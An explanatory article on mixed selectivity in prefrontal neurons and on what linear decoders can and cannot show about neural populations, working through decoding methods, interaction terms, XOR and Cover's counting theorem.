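# Mixed selectivity and what decoding from high-dimensional neural populations shows

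## Recording a population and decoding a variable from it

A nerve cell has mixed selectivity when its activity depends on several features of a situation together, such as which picture an animal sees and what it has to do with the picture. Such cells are found across the brain and are especially common in the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that supports planning and deliberate action. One such cell is hard to interpret alone, so researchers record from many cells and fit a statistical rule, called a decoder, that estimates from their joint activity what the animal saw or was about to do. The estimates are often accurate, and neuroscientists have often taken this accuracy as evidence that the brain area represents the decoded information. This inference is contested, and it is easier to judge with an understanding of what a recording contains and how a decoder is fitted.

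### From spikes to points in a space

Neurons communicate by spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. A fine electrode in the tissue picks up voltage changes from the cells around its tip, and software then infers which cell produced each pulse. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, describe the usual steps: a filter removes slow fluctuations, a threshold picks out candidate spikes, and a sorting program groups the candidates by the shape of their waveforms. Each group is a putative neuron, and researchers often have to correct the grouping by hand. Earlier studies mostly recorded neurons one after another, but current probes record many at once. *Asynchronous firing and off-states in working memory maintenance* reports 2,297 sorted neurons from thirteen sessions in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys, about 177 per probe insertion.

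A neuron's firing rate is its number of spikes in a time window divided by the window's length. Six spikes in 300 milliseconds make a rate of 20 spikes per second. The rate discards the timing of the spikes within the window. *Neural population coding* (Panzeri, Macke and colleagues, 2015) reviews work on hearing in which precisely timed spike patterns carried information that the rates of other neurons could not replace. So when a decoder fails to recover a variable from an area's firing rates, the area may still carry the variable in some other form.

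In the laboratory, an animal repeats a short task hundreds of times, and each repetition is called a trial. Suppose a monkey sees a picture of a cat or a dog, with a coloured border that signals whether the rule is to release a bar for the cat or for the dog. Picture and rule are task variables, features of the experiment that vary between trials. Each combination of their values is a condition, so this experiment has four. Averaging each neuron's firing rate over all the trials of one condition gives the population response for that condition, a list with one number per neuron. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, arrange these lists in a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each condition. Researchers who study single neurons examine the rows to find what makes each cell fire, whereas those who study populations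 examine the columns.

Each column also gives the coordinates of a point. With two neurons, each condition is a dot on a plane, with the first neuron's firing rate on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. A third neuron adds a third axis. With 177 neurons, the monkey's four conditions are four points in a space with 177 axes. This space can't be drawn, but distances, angles and flat boundaries keep their ordinary definitions in it. A neuron's spike count usually varies between trials of the same condition, so single trials scatter around these points and each condition forms a small cloud.

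Plotting a population's activity on the axes of only a few neurons can mislead. *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023) takes 80 neurons from the motor areas of a monkey reaching for one of three targets, and plots the trials on the axes of three of those neurons. The points show no grouping by target. This is only weak evidence against grouping in the full population, because the groups may still separate along a direction that combines many of the 80 axes.

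### Fitting a linear decoder and testing it

A linear decoder is a rule of exactly that kind. It multiplies each neuron's rate *r* by a weight *w*, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold *θ*:

*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ > *θ*

If the sum exceeds the threshold, the answer is "cat", and otherwise it is "dog". In the picture of points, the weights and threshold define a flat boundary (a line for two neurons, a plane for three, a hyperplane for more) between the points decoded as "cat" and those decoded as "dog".

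A decoder's weights need not follow the preferences of single neurons. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) makes this point with two measured signals, and a small example with invented numbers shows why. Neuron 1 averages 12 spikes per second for the cat and 8 for the dog, while neuron 2 averages 10 for both. The two also rise and fall together by up to 5 spikes per second from trial to trial, perhaps with the animal's alertness. Neuron 1 may therefore reach 13 for the dog on an alert trial and drop to 7 for the cat on a drowsy one, so a threshold on neuron 1 alone makes mistakes. Subtracting neuron 2's rate from neuron 1's cancels the shared fluctuation, leaving +2 for every cat and −2 for every dog. The best decoder therefore gives neuron 2 as large a weight as neuron 1, even though neuron 2 by itself does not distinguish the pictures, so a large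 weight is poor evidence that a neuron carries the variable.

In practice, researchers compute the weights from labelled trials. In *Learning-associated flexibility of cortical taste coding is impaired in Shank3 knockout mice*, for example, a mouse tasted either water or saccharin on each trial. The researchers turned each trial into a list of neural responses labelled "water" or "saccharin", then used a standard algorithm to find weights and a threshold that separated the two sets of lists.

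A decoder must be tested on trials that were not used to fit it. It has one weight per neuron, so with 200 neurons and 100 trials it can almost always find a boundary that sorts those trials perfectly, even if their labels are random. This is called overfitting. In the mouse experiment, the researchers used tenfold cross-validation, which splits the trials into ten parts, fits the decoder on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been used once as the test. The reported accuracy is the average over the ten tests.

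That accuracy has to be compared with the accuracy expected by chance. Guessing is right half the time with two equally common labels and a quarter of the time with four. If 80 percent of the trials showed cats, a decoder that always answered "cat" would be 80 percent accurate. Researchers often estimate the chance level by shuffling the labels among the trials and fitting the decoder again. For the mice, a thousand shuffles gave an average accuracy of 50 percent. The number of test trials also matters. With two equally common labels, guessing gets at least 28 of 50 trials right about a quarter of the time, so 56 percent accuracy would be unremarkable. On 500 trials, guessing would reach 56 percent less than once in two hundred attempts.

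A variable is decodable when a decoder can read it with above-chance accuracy from data not used to fit the decoder. An accuracy of 60 percent can meet this modest standard, but Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that such a result does not show whether the errors come from noisy measurement or from neural responses that no flat boundary can separate.

Many data sets combine neurons recorded on different days. To get a full list of rates, researchers build pseudo-trials by taking one trial from each neuron, all from the same condition, and treating them as if they had happened together. In *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, the researchers set aside 20 percent of each neuron's real trials before building any pseudo-trials, because no real trial must enter both a training and a test pseudo-trial. Pseudo-trials lose the fluctuations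 that neurons share, so the subtraction in the example of the cat and the dog would no longer cancel anything.

The choice of held-out data also matters. Kriegeskorte and Douglas imagine a decoder fitted on responses to one picture of a cat and one of a dog. It should succeed on new presentations of the same two pictures even when it reads activity from the retina, which does not sort animals into kinds, because any two different images produce different patterns there. Testing whether an area does sort them requires cats and dogs that were absent from the fit. Adding more pictures to the training set is no substitute if the same pictures return in the test. Most cross-validation holds back only trials, so every condition still appears in the training set.

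### Why neuroscientists prefer a weighted sum

Researchers prefer linear decoders partly for biological reasons, although more powerful decoders may well do better on a given data set. In the simplest model of a neuron, the cell weights each input by the strength of its connection, adds up the results, and fires if the total passes a threshold. A linear decoder does the same arithmetic. Miller and Fusi (2013), in *Limber Neurons for a Nimble Mind*, use this model for what they call a readout neuron, a cell that receives the activity of a population and turns it into a response. If a linear decoder succeeds, one further cell with suitable connections could extract the variable in a single step. Some neuroscientists call information in this format "explicit".

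The other reason to use a linear decoder is that it can do little by itself, so its success is better evidence of what the neurons have done. On the retina, for example, the patterns for cats and dogs are so entangled that no flat boundary separates them. An elaborate image-recognition program could still tell them apart from retinal activity, but the program would be doing the recognising, and its success would reveal little about what the retina had accomplished. The limitation of a linear decoder is that it misses information in more complicated formats.

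The biological argument shows only that a readout is possible. The experimenter chose the decoder's weights using the correct labels. The decoder's accuracy doesn't show whether any real cell receives input from enough of the population, through connections of the right strengths.

### The prefrontal cortex and its awkward cells

Much of the debate about decoding concerns the prefrontal cortex, which lies in front of the areas that control movement. *The prefrontal cortex* (Levy, 2023) describes it as the place where the brain can hold and rearrange thoughts about past, present and future instead of reacting at once to the senses. When the French neurologist François Lhermitte put his hands into those of patients with severe prefrontal injuries, they grasped them, even after he had asked them not to. The patients explained that they knew the instruction but could not help it. Rhesus monkeys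 have a comparable region on the side of the frontal lobe, with the same layered structure and elementary versions of the same abilities, such as keeping an item in mind for a few seconds. Most single-cell recordings come from these monkeys.

The first recordings suggested that prefrontal cells would be easy to label. *Functions of delay-period activity in the prefrontal cortex and mnemonic scotomas revisited* describes how two teams (Kubota and Niki, and Fuster and Alexander) recorded from monkeys that had to wait between a cue and their response. Some neurons fired steadily through the wait, and in Fuster's later work this sustained firing was missing on trials where the monkey made an error, so it was natural to call these neurons memory cells.

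Other cells could not be named this way. Miller and Fusi describe the traditional view that a neuron's activity always "means" one thing, such as leftward motion, and recall that for years experimenters kept finding "weird" neurons that fit no single message. A prefrontal cell might respond most to one picture during one task and to something unrelated during the next. Anatomy probably explains part of this, since these cells receive input from many senses and signals about value and memory.

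Common practice led researchers to overlook such cells. In The Transmitter's *This paper changed my life*, the neuroscientist Nancy Padilla-Coreano remembers learning to count the neurons that responded to a cue, call those the important ones and ignore the rest. Researchers also averaged the responses of different neurons. If one cell raises its rate by 5 for the cat and another lowers its rate by 5, the average does not change, so it cannot be used to tell the pictures apart. The alternative met some hostility. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, report that somebody at a major meeting accused one of them of "turning cortex into a bowl of porridge".

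A decoder can use these cells without a label for what each one responds to. Panzeri and colleagues explain that neurons with different preferences carry complementary information, so a varied population should usually provide more information as it grows, although in some recordings a small subset of cells holds nearly all of it.

### Decodable, used and represented

de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, use a household thermostat to explain what is missing from a decoding result. A temperature gauge sends a current down a wire, and the current turns on a heater. On their account the current counts as information only because the gauge affects it and it affects the heater.

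Suppose an electrician clips a meter to the wire and logs the current for a year. From the log, the electrician can tell when the room was cold. The electrician can also make a good guess at the season from a day's readings, because current flows far more in winter than in summer. If the mains voltage sags every evening, which weakens the current and makes the heater start late, the electrician can guess the mains voltage from the log too. All three variables are decodable from the wire.

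The heater does not use the season, since it would come on in a cold room in July just as it does in January. It does use the mains voltage in a thin sense, because the voltage affects the current, which changes what the heater does. But few people would say that the current represents the mains voltage. It represents the cold room, because its function is to convey that information to the heater. Similarly, Kriegeskorte and Douglas say that a pattern of brain activity represents something if its function is to convey that information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, use a similar definition and reject the inference from decodable to represented, which they call the decoder's dictum.

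De-Wit and colleagues point out that a neuron might fire vigorously whenever an object appears, even though its firing rate influences nothing else in the brain. An observer could decode the object's presence from that rate, but the rate would not be part of the brain's own code.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, also distinguish information that is present from information that later computations use, but they call the first kind "represented". In that vocabulary, the thermostat's wire represents the season. The stricter usage is clearer because it gives each claim its own word, and each claim needs different evidence. Held-out trials can show that information is present. Showing that it is used requires some way of tracing or changing its effects, and showing that it is represented also requires an argument about function. Held-out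 trials are by far the easiest of these to obtain. What does a decoder's success by itself show about use and representation when the population is large and its neurons respond in many different ways?

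## Neurons that respond to one variable and neurons that mix several

The experiment with the cat, the dog and the two rules has only four conditions, but they are enough to define the main ways in which a neuron can respond. Let *x* be 0 when the monkey sees the cat and 1 when it sees the dog. Let *y* be 0 under the rule "release for the cat" and 1 under the rule "release for the dog". Any neuron's average firing rates *r* in the four conditions then fit the equation

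*r* = *a* + *bx* + *cy* + *dxy*

*a* is the rate for the cat under the cat rule. The rate changes by *b* if the dog replaces the cat under that rule, and by *c* if the rule changes while the cat stays. If the two changes added up, the rate for the dog under the dog rule would be *a* + *b* + *c*. *d*, which statisticians call the interaction term, is the actual rate in that condition minus this sum.

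A neuron has pure selectivity if *d* is zero and only one of *b* and *c* is nonzero. It has linear mixed selectivity if *d* is zero and both *b* and *c* are nonzero. It has nonlinear mixed selectivity if *d* is nonzero, whatever *b* and *c* are. The table gives invented rates, in spikes per second, for one neuron of each kind.

| Selectivity | Cat, cat rule | Dog, cat rule | Cat, dog rule | Dog, dog rule | *b* | *c* | *d* |
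|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 10 | 18 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear mixed | 10 | 18 | 14 | 22 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Nonlinear mixed | 10 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 4 | −12 |

*d* is the effect of the picture under the dog rule minus its effect under the cat rule. For the linear mixed neuron, the dog adds 8 spikes per second under both rules, so *d* is 8 − 8 = 0. For the nonlinear mixed neuron, the dog adds 8 under the cat rule but removes 4 under the dog rule, so *d* is −4 − 8 = −12. Three of the linear neuron's rates are enough to predict the fourth. The same prediction for the nonlinear neuron would be 22, but the true rate is 10.

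### The label depends on the description

Suppose a neuron fires at 20 spikes per second whenever the monkey should release the bar and at 10 whenever it should hold on. Its rates, in the order of the table, are 20, 10, 10 and 20, so *d* is 20 and the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity for picture and rule. But an experimenter who had labelled the trials "release" and "hold" would call it pure. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example of a neuron that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward, which might count as unmixed if the variable were the value of the action. Whether a neuron counts as pure or mixed therefore depends on which variables the experimenter chooses.

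The interaction also depends on the scale used to measure firing rates. If the dog doubles a neuron's rate and the dog rule doubles it again, the rates are 5, 10, 10 and 20, and *d* is 5. On a logarithmic scale, the same two effects add exactly and the interaction is zero. In the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, eye position can multiply a cell's response to a visual stimulus in this way. Plain rates are the right scale for questions about linear decoders, because a linear decoder adds up rates, not their logarithms.

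### Measuring an interaction

Firing rates vary from trial to trial, so an estimate of *d* is almost never exactly zero. Researchers usually deal with this by using an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between conditions with the scatter of trials within each condition. It gives a ratio, *F*, for the effect of each variable and another for their interaction. *F* is close to 1 when there is only noise. Researchers usually accept an effect if noise alone would produce an *F* that large less than 5 percent of the time. Regression serves a similar purpose by estimating *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* directly, with a margin of error for each.

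These tests can miss real interactions. Because *d* is a difference between two differences, its standard error is twice that of the picture's average effect when every condition has the same number of trials. The tests can therefore easily misclassify a nonlinear neuron with few trials as linear or pure. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, add that some neurons may appear pure only because nobody has tested them with enough variables.

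The tests also produce false positives. With a 5 percent threshold, about five in every hundred neurons with no interaction will appear to have one. This share rises when each neuron is tested for more interactions. Three task variables allow four interactions (three pairs and the triple), so if the tests are independent, about 19 percent of neurons with no interactions will pass at least one by chance.

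The experimenter may also have left out a variable, a problem that more trials would not fix. Suppose the monkey fidgets mainly when it sees the dog under the dog rule, and a neuron responds only to fidgeting. Its firing rate will be high in that condition, and the analysis will report a strong interaction between picture and rule. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, demonstrate a similar effect in a simulation where it is known what each unit encodes. They trained an artificial network to keep track of three objects while moving through many rooms, and each unit came to carry information about only one object. In half of the rooms the objects were clustered along a line, so their positions were correlated. An experimenter who knew of only two objects would find that units tracking the third seemed to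 mix the other two.

*INTENSE* (Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the apparent mixing in real recordings comes from correlations between behavioural variables. The researchers recorded from the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, in 16 freely exploring mice, and compared each neuron's activity with 17 behavioural variables such as position, speed and rearing. At first, 1,480 neurons seemed selective for two or more variables. After the researchers accounted for correlations between the variables, 868 remained, so correlated behaviour explained 41 percent of the apparent mixing.

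Most of that drop came from rules that the researchers had set in advance for variables that overlap almost by definition. Freezing is a form of resting, for example, so a neuron selective for both is counted only once. The researchers also tested 260 pairs of related variables that these rules didn't cover. In 93 percent of the pairs, selectivity for each variable remained after they accounted for the other. The 41 percent therefore mostly measures double counting. It also includes both linear and nonlinear mixing, and the method can correct only for measured behaviour.

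### How common nonlinear mixing is

Published figures for nonlinear mixing range from almost none to about half of all neurons. At the low end, Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, recorded from the upper side of the prefrontal cortex and from the parietal cortex of two monkeys. Each monkey saw a white square and, after a three-second delay, a second square. If the two locations matched, the monkey had to keep its gaze still, and otherwise it had to look at the second square. Using only trials on which the locations matched, they tested for an interaction between a square's location and whether it came first or second.

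They found a significant interaction in 35 of 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7 percent) and 29 of 654 parietal neurons (4.4 percent). At a 5 percent threshold, false positives alone could account for the parietal figure and for about 20 of the 35 prefrontal neurons, which leaves a real but small excess in the prefrontal cortex. The average *F* for the interaction there was 1.04, barely above the value for noise. When the researchers compared the first square with the delay after it, the shares were 11.5 percent in the prefrontal cortex and 5.7 percent in the parietal cortex. For location combined with reward, the shares were near chance in both areas.

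If monkeys needed nonlinear mixing to do the task, it should be weaker when they make mistakes. Dang and colleagues found no such drop, with an average prefrontal *F* of 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on errors. But they note that there were few error trials and that mixing was already so rare that a decline would have been hard to see.

Vaccari and colleagues take a much stronger view, that nonlinear mixing is widespread in the cortex, including its sensory and motor areas. Some data sets do contain a lot of it. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2017), in *Hebbian Learning in a Random Network Captures Selectivity Properties*, analysed prefrontal recordings from two monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. In one version of the task the monkey judged whether a second sequence matched the first, and in the other it looked at the two pictures in the right order when shown a set of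 three. The four possible pictures and two versions of the task gave 24 conditions. Of 90 neurons, 46 had at least one significant interaction between the first picture, the second picture and the version of the task. Separate effects of these variables were even more common, appearing in 77 neurons, and only one neuron had an interaction without any of them.

Differences in method explain part of the gap between 8.7 percent and 51 percent. Lindsay and colleagues tested four interactions per neuron, so chance alone might have produced about 17 of the 46 neurons they found. They also excluded neurons that fired less than once per second on average or had fewer than ten trials in some condition, which reduced 248 recorded neurons to 90 in which effects were easier to detect. But 46 is still far more than 17, and the tasks also differed. More neurons may mix pictures with task demands than mix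 a square's location with its place in the sequence. The recordings are good evidence that nonlinear mixing exists in the prefrontal cortex, but a single percentage for the whole area would mean little without the variables and the test used to calculate it.

### Random connections and a threshold

Random connection strengths and a threshold are enough to produce a population in which some cells are pure and others mix. Suppose a cell receives input of strength 1 when the monkey sees the cat, 3 for the dog, 2 under the cat rule and 5 under the dog rule. In the order of the table, its total input is 3, 5, 6 and 8. These totals are linear, since the dog always adds 2 and the dog rule always adds 3. If the cell fires only when the total exceeds 7, it fires only for the dog under the dog rule, which is nonlinear mixing. With a threshold of 5.5, it fires for both pictures under the dog rule and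 for neither under the cat rule, so it is purely selective for the rule. Sederberg and Nemenman (2020), in *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties*, found that a random network could also reproduce choice-selective cells that might otherwise suggest specially wired groups of neurons.

Lindsay and colleagues tested whether random connections could account for the responses of their 90 neurons. They built a model in which groups of input cells represented the pictures and the versions of the task, connected these at random to 90 model prefrontal cells, and matched the noise to the recordings. When the model had as much pure selectivity as the recorded neurons, it had less mixed selectivity than they did.

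The cell with inputs 1, 3, 2 and 5 helps to explain why. Noise has the same effect as shifting the threshold. The cell keeps its pure selectivity for the rule while the threshold is between 5 and 6, a range of 1, which is the difference between the two variables' effects. It keeps its mixed selectivity, a preference for the dog under the dog rule, while the threshold is between 6 and 8, a range of 2, which is the smaller of the two effects. The mixed range is wider in this cell, but the pure range is wider whenever one variable's effect is more than twice the other's. Lindsay and colleagues calculate that this happens in 59 percent of cells with random, normally distributed connection strengths.

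They then added a simple form of Hebbian learning, in which connections that are already strong grow stronger. In the best-fitting version, each cell strengthened the inputs from its three strongest groups by a fifth, then scaled all its inputs down to keep their total constant. In the example, one step widens the range for mixing from 2 to 2.2 and narrows the range for pure selectivity from 1 to about 0.85. After six steps, the full model came close to the recorded amounts of mixed and pure selectivity. The researchers chose the number of steps to fit these same neurons, so the match shows only that random wiring plus a little learning can produce these amounts. Other mechanisms might also produce them.

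Two studies test whether learning increases mixing. *Emergence of Non-Linear Mixed Selectivity in Prefrontal Cortex after Training*, by Dang, Jaffe and colleagues (2020), compares prefrontal recordings from before and after monkeys learned to remember locations and shapes. Before training, the monkeys saw the same stimuli but only had to keep their gaze still. After training, nonlinear mixing was modestly more common for locations but had not increased for shapes. The evidence from mice more strongly supports an effect of learning. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports that mixed cells in the posterior cortex emerged as mice learned to compare a remembered cue with a visible one. The comparison group ran through the same maze and saw the same cue combinations, but never had to make a decision based on them.

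### Fewer errors for the same number of spikes

Mixing that arises so easily need not have a purpose, but neuroscientists have proposed several. The best known is that nonlinear mixing lets a simple readout neuron respond to many combinations of variables. In *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) propose instead that mixing protects information from noise.

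Suppose four neurons signal which of two pictures, a cat or a dog, is shown and which of two rules applies. In a pure code, one neuron stands for the cat, one for the dog and one for each rule. Two neurons are then active in every condition, say with 10 spikes each. In a fully mixed code, each neuron stands for one combination of picture and rule, so only one is active and it can fire 20 spikes for the same total. In both codes, when the cat changes to the dog, one neuron falls silent and another becomes active. The population response moves by √(10² + 10²), or about 14, in the pure code and by √(20² + 20²), or about 28, in the mixed one. A decoding error occurs when noise pushes a response more than halfway towards the response for another condition, so a larger distance means fewer errors.

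Counting spikes slightly overstates the mixed code's advantage. Johnston and colleagues mainly measure energy as the sum of squared firing rates, which penalizes concentrating spikes in one cell. The active neuron can then fire only about 14 spikes, and the distance is 20 instead of 28, still more than the pure code's 14. In general, with *K* variables and neurons that each respond to a combination of *O* of them, the squared distance between the closest conditions, divided by the energy, is 2*O*/*K*, so it grows steadily with the amount of mixing. Errors fall much faster than distance grows. In calculations with weak noise and five values per variable, pure codes made several orders of magnitude more errors than the best mixed codes.

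The most obvious disadvantage of mixing is that it takes more neurons. Three variables with ten values each require 30 neurons in a pure code and 1,000 in a fully mixed one. Johnston and colleagues calculate that some mixing is still worthwhile when they include the energy needed to keep all these cells alive, provided enough total energy is available. A decoder reading a fully mixed code also makes random errors, so it is as likely to mistake a line tilted at 90 degrees for one at 180 as for one at 100. When small mistakes matter less than large ones and energy is scarce, less mixing is better. Noise already present in the input can also remove the advantage of mixing.

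Johnston and colleagues looked for evidence in the brain's lateral intraparietal area, a parietal area that helps to control eye movements. Monkeys had to remember which of two categories a moving pattern belonged to, and on some trials they also had to make an eye movement unrelated to the category. Of 61 neurons, 31 responded to particular combinations of category and eye movement. No correct response in the task depended on such a combination, so making combinations easy to read out would not have helped the animals, but protection from noise would have helped with each variable separately.

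The result is consistent with the proposal, but also with other explanations. Random connections and a threshold would mix category and eye movement whether or not the mixing reduced errors, and the same neurons may well serve other tasks in which the combination matters. The result is also somewhat at odds with the 4.4 percent that Dang and colleagues found in a parietal sample that included the same area, although the two teams used different variables and different tests.

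Dorrell and colleagues suggest that mixing variables can also save energy. A firing rate cannot fall below zero, so a neuron whose rate goes down as well as up needs a baseline rate high enough to leave room for the decreases. If two variables never reach their lowest values together, one neuron that carries both can have a lower baseline than two separate neurons would need combined. This may explain why two experiments found different results in grid cells, neurons near the hippocampus that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. In one experiment, rewards stayed in fixed places, which ruled out many combinations of position and reward, and the cells' firing came to depend on both. In the other, all combinations remained possible, and the cells continued to signal position alone.

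## Why a linear decoder can read almost any variable from a varied population

The monkey's choice between releasing the bar and holding on shows how nonlinear mixing can help a simple readout neuron. With *x* = 1 for the dog and *y* = 1 for the dog rule, as before, holding on is correct when exactly one of *x* and *y* is 1, and releasing is correct otherwise. This relation is exclusive-or (XOR). Knowing only the picture or only the rule doesn't help predict the correct action.

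Tasks that require a comparison often have this form. In the maze task used in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, for instance, the XOR of the remembered and the visible cue determined where the reward was.

### One extra neuron

Suppose every neuron in the monkey's population has pure or linear mixed selectivity, so each rate has the form *a* + *bx* + *cy*, with no interaction term. Any weighted sum of these rates has the same form, *S* = *α* + *βx* + *γy*. In the two "release" conditions, *S* equals *α* and *α* + *β* + *γ*, which sum to 2*α* + *β* + *γ*. In the two "hold" conditions, *S* equals *α* + *β* and *α* + *γ*, which have the same sum.

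A decoder for "hold" needs a threshold *θ* that *S* exceeds in both "hold" conditions and in neither "release" condition. The "hold" total would then be greater than 2*θ* and the "release" total would be at most 2*θ*. The totals are equal, so no such threshold exists, whatever the weights are and however many additive neurons there are. The monkey could still do the task, but only if other cells mixed picture and rule before the signals reached the readout neuron.

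The same proof has a geometric form. In an additive code, the four population responses are the corners of a parallelogram, with the "release" conditions at opposite corners. The diagonals cross at their midpoints, so the two "release" responses have the same midpoint as the two "hold" responses. No flat boundary can separate the pairs, because that midpoint would have to lie on both sides of it. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, classified geometrical properties by the kind of computation needed to detect them. XOR is the smallest example of a property that no single weighted sum can detect.

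Now add one neuron that fires only for the dog under the dog rule. If one unit of firing is the difference between silent and active, its rate is *xy*. Together with a neuron that fires as *x* and another that fires as *y*, it allows the decoder

*x* + *y* − 2*xy*

which equals 0 for the cat under the cat rule, 1 in both "hold" conditions, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for the dog under the dog rule. A threshold of ½ gives the correct action every time. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, describe what has happened to the points. The extra neuron lifts one corner off the plane, the flat parallelogram becomes a tetrahedron, and a plane can now separate any of its corners from the rest.

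The extra neuron does not signal the correct action by itself, since it is silent in both "hold" conditions and in one "release" condition. Any other neuron with a nonzero interaction *d* would also work, because the decoder can use the *x* and *y* neurons to cancel its additive part. The decoder needs a weight of −2/*d* on that neuron. For the nonlinear neuron in the earlier table, with *d* = −12, the weight is 1/6. If *d* were −0.5, the weight would be 4, and the decoder would also multiply the neuron's noise by 4. A very small interaction is therefore enough in principle, but noise may make it useless in a real recording.

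### From one combination to every combination

A linear decoder that has *x*, *y* and *xy* can pick out each condition separately. The term *xy* is 1 for the dog under the dog rule and 0 for the other three conditions. Likewise, *x* − *xy* is 1 only for the dog under the cat rule, *y* − *xy* only for the cat under the dog rule, and 1 − *x* − *y* + *xy* only for the cat under the cat rule. (The constant 1 just shifts the threshold.) To read out any group of conditions, the experimenter adds the expressions for its members. For "hold", this gives (*x* − *xy*) + (*y* − *xy*), which is the XOR decoder again. Each of the four conditions can be inside or outside the group, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible labellings, and a linear decoder can produce all of them.

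This construction works for any number of conditions *P* whose population responses are affinely independent, meaning that no response lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the others. Three points are affinely independent if they are not on one line, and four if they are not on one plane. With affine independence, each condition has a weighted sum of the neurons' activity that takes one value everywhere on the flat space through the other responses and a different value at that condition's response. After shifting and rescaling, the sum is 1 for that condition and 0 for all the others. Adding these sums for any group of conditions gives 1 for conditions in the group and 0 for the rest, so all 2^*P* labellings are linearly separable. The experimenter has to fit separate weights for each labelling.

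Points placed at random in a space with enough dimensions are almost always affinely independent. Three random dots on a sheet of paper almost never fall on one line, and 24 random points in a space with 200 axes are almost certain to be affinely independent. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, use this random case as a reference point. If each neuron's average rate in each condition were a random number, and noise were modest, a linear decoder could read every dichotomy of the conditions, even though the population would not be organized around any of them. Successful decoding of one variable is therefore weak evidence that the neurons have any special arrangement for it.

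Responses to different conditions cannot be independent under an additive code, because every interaction between variables is exactly zero. Fusi and colleagues calculate that two variables with *k* values each have *k*² combinations, but additive neurons place them all in a flat space of at most 2*k* − 2 dimensions. With ten values per variable, the 100 conditions occupy at most 18 dimensions, whereas independence would require 99.

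Nonlinear neurons escape this limit only if they differ from each other. A thousand copies of the neuron that fires as *xy* add only one axis, and the extra copies only help average out noise. Fusi and colleagues therefore list diversity as a second requirement, alongside nonlinear mixing. Random connections can supply both. Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022) prove in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* that a wide enough layer of randomly connected units is very likely to make two sets of inputs linearly separable.

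### Cover's count

Most populations probably fall somewhere between an additive code and full independence. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published a formula for the number of labellings that a linear decoder can separate in such cases. Let *P* be the number of points, and let *N* be the number of dimensions they occupy plus one for the threshold. The number of separable labellings is

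*C*(*P*, *N*) = 2 Σ (*P* − 1 choose *k*), summed from *k* = 0 to *k* = *N* − 1

where (*P* − 1 choose *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* items from *P* − 1. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, which means that they have no accidental alignments, such as three points on one line in a plane. The underlying geometry is much older than its use for decoders. Cover and Efron trace it to Jakob Steiner, who proved the two- and three-dimensional cases in 1826.

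Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that works by adding one point at a time. Take a labelling of the existing points that some boundary separates. If such a boundary can also pass exactly through the new point, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling produces two new ones. If no separating boundary can pass through the new point, the point is stuck on one side and the old labelling produces only one. Making a boundary pass through a given point uses up one dimension of freedom, so the number of labellings that double is *C*(*P*, *N* − 1). Therefore

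*C*(*P* + 1, *N*) = *C*(*P*, *N*) + *C*(*P*, *N* − 1)

This is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle, which is why the formula is a sum of binomial coefficients.

The parallelogram is an example of the rule, with *N* = 3 because its corners lie in a plane. Leaving out the dog under the dog rule gives three corners, and lines can produce all eight labellings of them. In six of the eight, the line can pass through the omitted corner, so that corner can take either label, which gives twelve labellings of the full parallelogram. The other two put the cat under the cat rule on one side and both "hold" conditions on the other. The omitted corner must then be on the "hold" side, so these two give only one labelling each. The total is 14 of 16, and the two labellings that a line cannot produce are XOR and its reverse.

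With more conditions, the number of dimensions makes a far greater difference. The prefrontal experiment that Lindsay and colleagues analysed had 24 conditions, which can be labelled in 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 ways. Purely additive neurons could provide three dimensions for the first picture (one fewer than its four values), three for the second and one for the version of the task. The threshold adds one more, so *N* is 8. The table gives Cover's count for this and several other values of *N*.

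| *N*, threshold included | Separable labellings of 24 conditions | Share of all labellings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,096 | 0.02% |
| 8 | 781,312 | 4.7% |
| 12 | 8,388,608 | 50% |
| 16 | 15,995,904 | 95.3% |
| 20 | 16,773,120 | 99.98% |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 100% |

The share of labellings that a linear decoder can read rises steeply around *N* = 12, half the number of conditions. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) puts this another way. As randomly labelled points in general position are added, a linear decoder can separate 2*N* of them on average before it fails. A population with only two-thirds of the maximum number of dimensions already lets a decoder read 95 percent of labellings.

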